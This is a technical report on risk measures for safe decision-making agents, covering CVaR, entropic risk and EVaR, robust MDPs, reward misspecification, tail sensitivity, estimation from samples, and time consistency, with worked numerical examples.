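These formulas are the dual representation, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states for a finite number of outcomes. This form follows from the axioms. With n outcomes, a random cost is a list of numbers z₁, …, zₙ, and ρ is a function of that list. Any convex function is the highest of the planes that touch it from below, and each plane has the form q₁z₁ + … + qₙzₙ − k. Monotonicity makes the weights q non-negative, since raising a cost must not lower the score. Translation invariance makes them add up to one, since adding 1 to every cost must raise the score by exactly 1. The weights are therefore probabilities, and k is the penalty. Positive homogeneity makes every plane pass through zero, which removes the penalty.

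Subadditivity follows from this form because the score of Z + Z′ uses a single model, while the separate scores of Z and Z′ can each use the model that is worst for that cost.

### Policy B under its worst model

For CVaR, 𝒬 contains every model that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its reference probability, or 20 times at α = 5%. The worst model for policy B therefore raises the probability of a cost of 500 from 0.01 to 0.2 and that of a cost of 50 from 0.02 to 0.4, leaving 0.4 for a cost of zero. The expected cost under this model is 0.2 × 500 + 0.4 × 50 = 120, which equals the CVaR found earlier.

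For the entropic measure, the penalty is (1/θ) times the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. Relative entropy is the average, under Q, of ln(Q/P), and it is zero only when the two models agree. The worst-case model is P with each outcome's probability multiplied by exp(θz), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. EVaR replaces the penalty with a hard limit, taking the worst case over all models whose relative entropy is at most ln(1/α), which is about 3.0 when α is 5%.

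| Measure | Chance of 0 | Chance of 50 | Chance of 500 | Expected cost | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 97% | 2% | 1% | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 39% | 1% | 60% | 299 | 208 | 91 |
| EVaR, α = 5% | 22% | 1% | 77% | 384 | 0 | 384 |

EVaR is never below CVaR because every model that respects the twentyfold cap has a relative entropy of at most ln 20, so it also belongs to EVaR's set. VaR has no row because it is not convex and so has no such representation.

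### Protection against errors in the model

A risk-averse agent is also robust to some errors in its probabilities. B's true average cost is at most 120 as long as no outcome is more than twenty times as likely as the agent thinks. An agent that minimizes expected cost has much less protection. It prefers B to the sure cost of 10, but if the true chance of disaster is 2% instead of 1%, B costs 11 on average and the sure cost would have been the better choice.

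This means the tail level is also a tolerance for error. The agent picks A at any tail level below 60%, which corresponds to a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A designer who suspects that the true probabilities of harm are more than 1.7 times the estimates has a reason to choose A even without being risk-averse.

The entropic measure gives a guarantee for every model: the true average cost is at most the score plus (1/θ) times the relative entropy of the true model with respect to P. The guarantee is therefore weaker for models further from P. If the true chance of B's disaster is 20% and the chance of the 50 stays at 2%, the relative entropy is about 0.43. At θ = 0.01, the guarantee is 91 + 43 = 134, and the true average is 101.

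### One budget for the run, or one for each step

In a Markov decision process, the errors are in the transition probabilities and can occur at every step. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves two equivalences between robust and risk-sensitive problems for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In each equivalence, the two problems have the same optimal action in every state.

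Osogami's first result is that minimizing nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at each step, is the same as minimizing the worst expected cost when every transition probability can be up to 1/α times its nominal value at every step. The basic version assumes the state and action determine each step's cost, and Osogami extends it to random costs and to weighted averages of CVaR. His second result concerns exponential utility, and therefore the entropic measure of the total cost. Here the worst case is taken over all models that add no new transitions, with a relative-entropy penalty at each step. Osogami's paper multiplies this penalty by θ, but the correct factor is 1/θ. Using θ would give B a score of almost 500 instead of 91.

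Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved the counterpart for the CVaR of a run's total cost in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. In their result, an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any possible run is at most 1/α. For a given policy over a finite number of steps, the worst expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR.

The score is much higher when the adversary has a separate budget for each stage than when it has one budget for the whole run. Suppose the two independent machines of the previous section are two stages of one run, each with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 100. With separate budgets, the adversary can raise both failure probabilities to 80%, so the score is 160. Both stages then fail in 64% of runs, 400 times the 0.16% under the model. With one budget, the adversary can make a double failure at most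 twenty times as likely, and the score is 103.2, as before. Over ten such stages, the mean cost is 40, the CVaR of the whole run is about 213 and the nested CVaR is 800.

The adversary with a single budget has to remember what happened earlier. In the two-stage example, under the worst model the second stage is certain to fail if the first succeeded, but has at most a 14% chance of failing if the first failed. Chow and colleagues write each factor as if it depended only on the current and previous states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states the general result, in which the probabilities can depend on the whole history.

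*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends this work to continuous states and unbounded costs, and derives cases in which the robust problem is equivalent to minimizing a coherent risk measure. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on the version with one budget for the whole run.

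Chow and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. They planned on one map, then displaced each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran each policy 400 times over 20 altered maps. The policy that minimized the mean failed in more than 120 runs. The policy that minimized CVaR at 11% failed in 5, and its successful runs had about 4% higher cost. The planning algorithm is one of the dynamic programs on the dual form that can return the wrong policy, but the failure counts were measured in simulation and don't depend on the algorithm being correct.

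The theorem does not explain this result, because a displaced obstacle causes a crash in a cell where the original map had none, and no reweighting of the original probabilities can produce such a crash. The cautious policy more likely did well because it kept its distance from obstacles, which happened to help with this kind of error too.

### Errors that reweighting cannot reach

Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that the reweighting behind CVaR multiplies probabilities, so an event with zero probability in the model still has zero probability after reweighting. If the model of policy B omits the disaster and lists only a 2% chance of a cost of 50, then CVaR, the entropic measure and EVaR all score B at 50 or less, whatever their parameters, and the agent would prefer B to a sure cost of 51.

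This is a practical problem for an agent that learns from experience. After 100 runs of B, the agent has a 37% chance of never having seen the disaster. If it hasn't, and it estimates its probabilities from those runs, its model assigns the disaster zero probability and reweighting can't change that. The designer then has to add the missing outcome by hand, or define the set of models by a distance that permits new outcomes.

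The set 𝒬 can also have the wrong shape. CVaR at 5% permits the same factor of twenty whether the agent has seen a transition a million times or twice. Real errors are also often linked. If a drone's designer underestimates the wind, the probabilities are wrong over the whole route. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that shared parameters couple the errors in different states. A set that lets each state have its own worst case includes combinations that no single wind speed could produce, so the agent is too cautious. Such sets remain popular because they keep planning tractable, while robust planning with coupled errors is computationally hard in general.

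Wang and Chapman consider worst-case design suitable when engineers know the bounds on the disturbances, those bounds do not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. The same conditions make sense for a set of models, and a tail level chosen by convention meets none of them.

### Chance and ignorance

So far one number has covered two kinds of uncertainty. A drone may crash because of a gust whose frequency the designer knows well, or because the designer has misjudged how often gusts occur. Suppose the chance of B's disaster is 0.5% with probability 90% and 5.5% with probability 10%. The average chance is still 1%, so the distribution of a single run's cost is unchanged, and every law-invariant measure gives B the same score as before.

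Over a thousand runs, B costs about 3,500 in total if the low figure is right and about 28,500 if the high one is, compared with 10,000 for A. Random variation between runs roughly cancels over that many runs, but the error from using the wrong figure does not, because it affects every run.

A designer can apply one risk measure to chance within each model and another to the uncertainty between models. With the expectation within each model and CVaR at 10% across models, B scores 28.5 per run and the agent picks A, even though it is neutral toward chance. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this structure, with coherent measures at both levels. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) instead makes CVaR robust to a set of possible transition models. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic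 Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that applying a risk measure over models gives the ordinary Markov decision process when the measure is the expectation over a single known model, and the robust one when it is the worst case over a suitable set of models.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

None of this helps if the cost Z omits the harm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and the robot drives straight into the lava it meets.

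Suppose the reward as written assigns a certain cost of 10 to the route through the lava and a certain cost of 14 to a detour. Every measure in this report scores a certain cost at its own value, so the robot takes the lava route however risk-averse it is. Risk aversion can even make the choice worse. If the detour instead has a cost of 8 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1, its mean cost is 9, and a risk-neutral robot takes it. Its CVaR at 5% is 18, so a robot that minimizes CVaR takes the lava route.

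Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function the better the behavior it produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in training under the written reward)

A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this model of the designer into a posterior, a probability for each candidate true reward. Because the training environment contained no lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behavior there, so the written reward is not evidence for one over the other. The posterior therefore narrows down the true reward for grass but leaves the reward for lava uncertain.

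The robot still has to decide what to do with the posterior. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) maximizes expected reward over it, which is equivalent to planning with the average candidate. That can fail here. Suppose three candidates are equally likely: lava adds 1,000 to the cost, adds nothing, or saves 1,000. On average the lava route still costs 10, so the robot takes it. The alternative is to apply the risk measure across the candidate rewards R:

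CVaR_α over R of E[Z_R]

Here Z_R is the cost of the run if R is the true reward. At α = 5%, the lava route scores 1,010 and the detour scores 14, so the robot takes the detour.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other options, such as using the worst candidate reward for each state, using the worst for each trajectory, or comparing with the reward of some baseline features. Choosing the worst candidate for each state is more cautious than choosing it for each trajectory, because a different reward can apply at every step. A baseline helps because adding a constant to one candidate can change which candidate is worst without changing which behavior is best under it.

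In the grid-world tests of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot with inferred rewards and risk-averse planning avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings, and the robot went to the target that both identified. A robot that followed the written reward literally failed both tests. These worlds are small, and the robot's features can distinguish lava from dirt. If they could not, no candidate reward would penalize lava specifically, much as reweighting cannot give weight to an outcome with zero probability. A drawback of the method is that the robot also avoids harmless terrain that is unfamiliar, such as a newly paved road.

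### Rewards learned from human feedback

Many agents now learn their reward from people, who compare pairs of runs and choose the better one. Some comparisons are careless or malicious. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent that optimizes the CVaR of the whole run while an adversary flips up to C of its K comparison labels.

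The dual representation shows why CVaR makes bad labels more damaging. If the true cost of B's disaster is 1,000 and the agent has learned 500, the error in B's mean is 5 but the error in its CVaR at 5% is 100. The factor of twenty that protects the agent from errors in the probabilities also magnifies reward errors on the worst outcomes.

Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons that involve features the agent knows little about, because a flipped label does the most damage there. They bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. When the transition probabilities are known, the main terms are, up to logarithmic factors,

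(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

Here d is the number of reward features, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly a difference in reward affects which run people prefer. Moving from the mean to CVaR at 5% multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the method consistently had lower regret with the weighting than without it.

The guarantee requires an upper bound on the number of flipped labels and a true reward that is linear in known features. The agent is also averse to risky outcomes but optimistic about the unknown reward, so it tries the policy that looks best under some reward consistent with the data. This is an efficient way to learn when mistakes do little harm, but a robot that knew nothing about lava might well enter it. Ni and Lai also mention an earlier method that applies CVaR to uncertainty about the reward and learns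 from a fixed set of data.

### Law invariance when the probabilities are doubtful

Suppose the rescue robot from the previous section again has two routes, each with a 4% chance of a breakdown that causes a loss of 100. The 4% estimate comes from ten years of records for the first route and from an engineer's guess for the second. Every law-invariant measure still gives the two routes the same score, which is 80 for CVaR at 5%.

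Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partially Law-Invariant Risk Measures*, propose a weaker axiom than law invariance. The designer specifies a class 𝒢 of events whose probabilities are trustworthy, such as coin tosses or simulations with known parameters. The axiom requires two costs with the same distribution to have the same score only if both depend only on events in 𝒢. It therefore permits a higher score for a stock's return than for a coin-toss payoff with the same estimated distribution.

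One measure that satisfies the axiom is the highest CVaR over a set of models that all agree about 𝒢. If the records are trustworthy but the probability the engineer guessed at could be anything up to 8%, the first route still scores 80 and the second scores 100. The robot takes the well-documented route, although the best estimates for the two are identical. Without full law invariance, weighted averages of CVaR no longer describe the whole family of measures. Shen and colleagues recover a formula of that type only under a stronger version of their axiom.

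Majumdar and Pavone recommend both full law invariance and learning a robot's attitude to risk from people. They also cite experiments in which people avoid gambles with unknown odds, a preference that a law-invariant measure cannot reproduce. Wherever the odds are in doubt, a designer must therefore drop one of the two recommendations. Full law invariance is reasonable for a casino game or a well-tested component. Partial law invariance is easier to defend for a learning agent in an unfamiliar situation, but the designer must then specify which probabilities the agent should trust.

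## Tail sensitivity: how much a rare catastrophe counts

Even when every probability in the model is right, the measures differ in how much weight they give a rare catastrophe. The table scores a policy that has zero loss unless a catastrophe happens. The first column of scores is for a catastrophe that causes a loss of 1,000 and happens once in 1,000 runs. The other columns are for a catastrophe that is ten times worse, ten times rarer, or a thousand times rarer.

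| Measure | 1,000, once in 1,000 | 10,000, once in 1,000 | 1,000, once in 10,000 | 1,000, once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.001 | 2 | 110 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.95 | 19 | 187 | 1.9 | 0.019 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 314 | 9,309 | 116 | 2.2 |
| EVaR, α = 5% | 534 | 5,336 | 398 | 258 |
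| Worst case | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

VaR is zero throughout because the catastrophe is always less likely than 5%. VaR also ignores the disaster in Majumdar and Pavone's ten-billion example, because the disaster's 20% chance lies entirely within the worst 30% of outcomes, which VaR leaves out. CVaR at 30% is about 2.7 for the safe policy and about 6.7 billion for the disastrous one. VaR also gives the right choice once α is below 20%, but to set α that low, the designer has to know how likely the disaster is.

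Many robot planners use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds some level c. Requiring P(Z > c) ≤ α is the same as requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ c, so a chance constraint, like VaR, ignores how far the cost exceeds c. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not when the severity of the harm varies.

### The limit on CVaR

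For costs that are never negative, CVaR cannot exceed the expected cost divided by α:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ E[Z]/α

CVaR at level α counts a catastrophe at most 1/α times its expected cost, or twenty times at α = 5%. This limit follows from the minimization formula for CVaR. If Z is the cost of the catastrophe, setting the trial threshold s to zero gives E[Z]/α, and the minimum over all thresholds cannot be larger. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) works out a case that reaches the limit, in which a cost of c with probability p ≤ α has a CVaR of pc/α. Because CVaR is subadditive, adding a catastrophe to a policy that has other costs cannot raise its CVaR by more than E[Z]/α.

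An agent that minimizes CVaR at the 5% level is risk-neutral within the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose one controller has a loss of 100 in 5% of runs and no loss otherwise. A second has a loss of 99 in those runs, except that one run in a million has a loss of 40,000. Their CVaRs are 100 and about 99.8, so the agent picks the second. It accepts a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40,000 to reduce the loss in an ordinary bad run by 1. An agent that minimizes the average loss makes the same choice.

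CVaR at 5% is only mildly cautious about events of probability one in a million. It scores such an event at 1/50,000 of its loss. If the alternative is a sure loss of 10, the agent takes the gamble unless the catastrophe's loss exceeds 500,000. The designer can lower α to one in a million, which scores the event at its full loss, but the agent then needs many more runs to estimate the score.

Expectiles have a similar limit. In the dual form given by Emmer and colleagues, the worst-case model can weight one outcome at most τ/(1 − τ) times as heavily as another. With τ = 0.95, a catastrophe counts for at most 19 times its contribution to the expected loss.

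### Measures with no such limit

Because the entropic measure weights costs exponentially, a catastrophe with cost c and small probability p has little effect on the score until c reaches about ln(1/p)/θ. Beyond that point, each extra unit of cost adds nearly a full unit to the score. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe at θ = 0.01, that point is about 1,400. A cost of 1,000 gives a score of 2.2, a cost of 2,000 gives about 620, and a cost of 10,000 gives about 8,600.

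Past the turning point, the probability has little effect on the score. If the catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 happens once in a billion runs instead of once in a million, its score falls only from about 8,600 to 7,900. A designer who adds a speculative disaster to the model therefore needs to estimate its severity well, which may be as hard as estimating its probability. With CVaR, a tenfold error in either the severity or the probability changes the score of a rare catastrophe tenfold.

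EVaR is even less sensitive to rarity than CVaR. At the 5% level, its limit on relative entropy allows the worst-case model to raise a probability of one in a million to about 26%, whereas CVaR's limit allows only twenty in a million. An agent that minimizes EVaR at this level would accept a certain loss of 257 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. That is hard to defend unless the designer has almost no confidence in the one-in-a-million figure. The worst-case measure goes further and ignores probability altogether.

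### Harm with no natural upper bound

Some harms, such as wildfire damage, have no obvious maximum. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) calls a cost light-tailed if its exponential average is finite for some positive θ. If very large costs are too likely for any such θ to exist, the distribution is heavy-tailed and the entropic measure is infinite for every positive θ. EVaR is then also infinite at any α below 1, which *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists as one of EVaR's shortcomings.

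A cost that is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger level z with probability 1/z² has a mean of 2. At the settings in the table, its VaR is about 4.5, its expectile 5.4 and its CVaR 8.9, while its entropic measure, EVaR and worst case are all infinite. Halving the chance of every large cost would leave those three infinite, so an agent using one of them would score the safer policy no better than the original.

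The designer could cap the cost, but the cap then determines the entropic score. At θ = 0.01, a cap of 10,000 gives a score of about 8,200 and a cap of 100,000 gives about 97,700. Neither cap changes the CVaR by more than 0.002. The designer could instead replace relative entropy with Rényi entropy, which generalizes it. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) uses Rényi entropy to define versions of EVaR that stay finite if E[|Z|^p] is finite for some p above 1.

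CVaR and expectiles need a finite mean. If the cost exceeds z with probability 1/z, the mean is infinite. Every law-invariant coherent measure is then infinite too, because CVaR is never below the mean. The agent would not detect this from its data, since the average of any finite sample is finite. Its estimate of CVaR at 5% would tend to rise by roughly 46 with every tenfold increase in the number of runs.

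VaR remains finite in this case, at 20 for α = 5%, but it penalizes diversification when the tails are heavier still. Emmer and colleagues cite a result for independent, identically distributed costs, where the probability that a cost exceeds z falls roughly as z^(−β). As α approaches zero, VaR is subadditive for such costs if and only if β is at least 1. With β = ½, the VaR of two such costs combined is about four times the VaR of one.

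### How many runs an estimate needs

So far the probabilities have been known, but a learning agent usually has to estimate them from runs, and it may never have seen the events that matter most. An event with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring in each run is absent from 10,000 independent runs about 37% of the time. A designer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million for a one-in-a-million event.

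If n runs contain no catastrophe, the designer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only catastrophe probabilities above about 3/n. After 10,000 such runs, the probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 per run. A catastrophe with loss c could then contribute as much as 0.006c to the CVaR at 5%, but the estimate from those runs would include none of it.

An estimate of CVaR at 5% from 100 runs is the average cost of the worst five. Suppose the agent runs policy B 100 times and incurs the cost of 50 twice, as expected. If the disaster that costs 500 never occurs, the estimate is 100/5 = 20. If it occurs once, the estimate is 600/5 = 120, which is the correct value, and if it occurs twice, the estimate is 220. Relying on only five of the 100 runs also makes training slow.

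The entropic measure depends even more on whether the sample includes the disaster. At θ = 0.01, its true value for B is 91, but the estimate from the 100 runs without a disaster is 1.3, so the agent prefers B to A's sure cost of 10. The CVaR estimate of 20 is also much too low, but the agent still picks A because CVaR gives heavy weight to the two costs of 50.

Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, show that estimates of the entropic risk measure from a sample are too low on average. This happens because the logarithm is concave, so the average of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the average. In their simulated insurance example, the more risk-averse insurers significantly underestimated their risk with 500 observations, even though the losses were light-tailed. Sadana and colleagues correct the bias by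 fitting a distribution with a separate component for the tail and resampling from it. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit did not correct it adequately.

Mansouri explains that if costs lie between zero and a known maximum b, the error of a CVaR estimate from n runs is at most of order b/√(nα), where α is the tail level. The effective sample size is therefore nα, the expected number of runs in the tail, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. Lowering α raises the maximum weight a catastrophe can have, 1/α, but it reduces the effective sample size by the same factor, which makes the estimate less precise. At a tail level of one in a million, it takes 100 million runs to put an expected 100 of them in the tail.

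Heavy tails make estimation much slower. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that E[Z^(1+λ)] is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to

(1/α) · n^(−λ/(1+λ))

and they prove that no method can achieve a better rate without stronger assumptions. At λ = 1, halving the error takes four times as many runs. At λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as many, and at λ = 0.1 about 2,000 times as many.

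For heavy-tailed costs, Prashanth and colleagues use an estimator that discards any cost above a limit, which rises with the number of runs. To set the limit, the designer must know a bound on E[|Z|^p] for some p above 1, where Z is the cost of a run. Discarding extreme costs makes the estimate more stable, but it is a drawback for safety because a real disaster early in training may exceed the limit and be left out.

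### Extrapolating from bad runs and simulating more of them

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. It uses moderately bad runs, which are more common, to estimate how bad the worst ones will be. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, apply it to agents whose policies are neural networks. Their method chooses a threshold u and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed it:

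P(Z − u > y, given Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excess and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. With r = P(Z > u)/α, the CVaR is then approximately

u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · [1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs cost more than 100, and the fit gives σ = 20 and ξ = 0.25. For α = 0.01%, the plain estimate would use only the single worst run, whereas the formula uses all 500 and gives about 524. But the formula's result is very sensitive to ξ. It would be about 1,050 with ξ = 0.4, and it falls to about 244 as ξ approaches zero.

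The formula requires ξ below 1, since otherwise the mean is infinite. Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit the curve by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, which requires ξ below ½. A low threshold provides more data, but a high one makes the approximation more accurate. If no threshold passes a test of fit, the method uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead. In a test on hedging financial positions, policies trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on ordinary CVaR estimates, and behaved similarly in normal conditions.

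This kind of extrapolation assumes that the worst outcomes continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. That assumption is plausible for market losses, which vary continuously, but it fails for policy B, where a sample with costs of 0 and 50 gives no evidence that a cost of 500 is possible. A new kind of failure may have no milder version for the agent to learn from.

Sometimes an engineer can measure how close each run came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query to a language model would produce an unwanted behavior, even if no failure occurred in testing, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later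 queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and because it relies on ten values, it is sensitive to which queries are tested.

Importance sampling makes disasters more frequent in the simulator. Each simulated run is then weighted by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator, to correct the average. For policy B, the designer could simulate with the worst-case model for CVaR from the previous section, which makes both harmful outcomes twenty times as frequent, so each gets a weight of 0.05. With 100 runs, the standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 19, compared with about 100 for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 2,700 runs to do as well.

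Importance sampling requires a simulator whose probabilities the designer can change, and the designer must know the true probabilities to calculate the weights. If the model gives the disaster one-tenth of its true probability, importance sampling will precisely estimate the wrong number. Long runs are harder because the weights multiply from step to step, so a few runs can dominate the average. The designer also has to know which events to make more frequent, so the technique doesn't help with a disaster nobody has thought of.

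### Should one disaster move the estimate?

A measure that reacts strongly to rare disasters also reacts strongly to errors in the data. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) started with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, which had a VaR of $8.887 million and a CVaR of $9.291 million at α = 1%. They then added a single scenario and varied its size. The effect on VaR is bounded however large the new loss is, while the effect on CVaR grows linearly with the loss. Their formula implies that adding a $20 million loss raises the CVaR by about 12%, and adding a $200 million loss roughly triples it.

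Cont and colleagues call an estimator robust if a small change in the true distribution has only a small effect on the distribution of the estimates. By their standard, moving 0.1% of the probability is a small change even if it moves to a loss of ten billion. A weighted average of VaRs can therefore be robust only if it puts no weight on the most extreme outcomes. This conflicts with Acerbi's condition for subadditivity, which requires that a worse outcome never get less weight than a better one, so no weighted average of VaRs can be both robust and subadditive.

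Cont and colleagues propose a robust alternative that averages the VaRs between two tail levels, α₁ and α₂, and so leaves out the very worst outcomes. For policy B, the average between 1% and 5% is 25, because the disaster drops out. A smaller α₁ keeps this disaster but still drops rarer ones. They also note that if α₁ is below 1/n, the estimate is indistinguishable from ordinary CVaR. The alternative is therefore more robust than CVaR only when the sample is large enough that it likely contains the events the measure leaves out.

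VaR estimates are not always robust either. The robustness result requires the quantile to be unique, and it often isn't when costs take only a few distinct values. For policy B at α = 3%, the estimate is 0 if at most 3% of runs have a nonzero cost and 50 otherwise. Each happens about half the time, however many runs the agent collects, so the agent keeps switching between A and B. VaR estimates are also sensitive to outliers if the designer first fits a normal distribution to the costs, because an outlier's effect on the estimate then grows with the square of its size.

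Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are real events, not measurement errors. Insurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer a definition of robustness based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures a change in a distribution by multiplying the probability moved by how far it moves. Under this definition, a new 0.1% chance of losing ten billion is a very large change, so a risk measure can react strongly to it and still be robust. CVaR and expectiles are both robust in this sense.

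The reply is even stronger for safety, because a crash usually leaves clear evidence. If an agent has a real disaster in its hundredth run of policy B, its 5% VaR estimate will probably stay at zero and the agent will keep using B. But its CVaR estimate rises by about 100, the most that one run in 100 can change it when no cost exceeds 500.

The data can still contain errors, such as a crash reported by a faulty sensor or a mislabeled reward. Mulumudi and colleagues show that, with heavy tails, changing a single observation can reverse which of two options has the lower estimated CVaR, even if one is clearly better. They propose an estimator that resists corrupted data by splitting the runs into blocks, limiting the largest costs in each, and taking a median across the blocks. But the median also removes rare disasters that really happened. If 100 runs of policy B form ten blocks and one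 block contains the disaster, the median is almost the same as if the disaster had never occurred.

Engineers can often tell a faulty record from a real disaster, though no formula can do so from the size of the loss alone. With CVaR at α = 5%, they need to check only the worst five runs out of 100.

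## Time consistency: whether the agent will keep to its own plan

An agent that chooses a plan before a run can score its options again halfway through, when it knows more. If it minimizes expected cost, it has no reason to change a plan that already allowed for what it has learned, because the expected cost at the start is the average of the expected costs it may calculate later. Most other risk measures lack this property, so an agent that uses them may abandon its plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

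### Scores that change with information

A static risk measure scores the total cost Z once, at the start. A conditional risk measure scores Z at a later step, using probabilities updated on everything the agent has seen so far. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of these measures, with ρ₀ for the start, ρ₁ for the first step and so on. An agent that recalculates CVaR at 5% after every step uses a dynamic measure.

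This definition does not require the scores at different steps to agree. A nested risk measure makes them agree by construction. It applies a one-step measure σ to the last step, treats the result as a known cost, applies σ to the step before that, and continues back to the start. For a run of three steps,

ρ₀(Z) = σ(σ(σ(Z)))

where each σ uses only the information available at its own step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that papers on reinforcement learning often use "dynamic" and "nested" interchangeably, although a dynamic measure need not be nested.

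A dynamic measure is time consistent if it never reverses a comparison that comes out the same way in every later situation:

If ρ₁(Z) ≤ ρ₁(Z′) in every situation at step 1, then ρ₀(Z) ≤ ρ₀(Z′)

The same must hold for every later pair of neighboring steps. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) shows that this condition is equivalent to ρ₀(Z) = ρ₀(ρ₁(Z)). At step 1 the score ρ₁(Z) is a known amount, and the score of a known amount is the amount itself. Z and ρ₁(Z) therefore have the same score in every situation at step 1, so they must also have the same score at the start. Repeating this substitution at every step gives the nested form, so every time-consistent measure is nested.

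### A coin that changes the agent's mind

Suppose an agent minimizes CVaR at α = 2/3, the average cost over the worst two-thirds of outcomes. A fair coin sends it to either a safe state, where the cost is always 0, or a risky state, where the cost is 10 with probability 1/3 and −10 (a gain) with probability 2/3.

The CVaR in the safe state is 0. In the risky state, the worst two-thirds of outcomes are the third that cost 10 and another third that cost −10, so the CVaR is also 0. At the start, costs of 10, 0 and −10 have probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The worst two-thirds are the sixth that cost 10 and the half that cost 0, so the CVaR is (10/6)/(2/3) = 2.5.

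Suppose someone offers the agent a sure cost of 1 instead. At the start, the agent accepts, because 1 is less than 2.5. After the coin lands, it would refuse the same offer in either state, because both states score 0. Majumdar and Pavone use a similar example, also with CVaR at two-thirds, to argue that a robot can judge a situation dangerous even when it is favorable however the uncertainty resolves.

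The scores differ because they average over different outcomes. At the start, the worst two-thirds of outcomes include the zero-cost outcomes of the safe state and exclude the gain of 10. Once the agent is in the risky state, half of the probability of that gain falls within the worst two-thirds and cancels the loss.

The problem also occurs at more usual tail levels than two-thirds. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives an example at 1%, converted here to costs with 10 added to each. It again starts with a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the plan costs 10 with probability 0.6% and 7.5 with probability 2%. If it lands tails, the plan costs 10 with probability 0.9%. In all other cases, the plan costs nothing. The CVaR is 9 after either result but 9.375 at the start, so the agent would accept a sure cost of 9.2 in place of the plan before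 the coin toss but refuse it afterwards.

With a fixed tail level, CVaR at the start is never below the average of the later CVaRs. This follows from the minimization formula for CVaR. At the start, the agent has to use one threshold s for every later state, whereas afterwards it can choose the best threshold for the state it is in. An agent that keeps the tail level fixed therefore tends to become less cautious as the run goes on.

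### Why law invariance leaves only the entropic measure

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic measure is the only dynamic risk measure that is law invariant, time consistent and relevant:

ρₜ(Z) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ), given the history up to step t]

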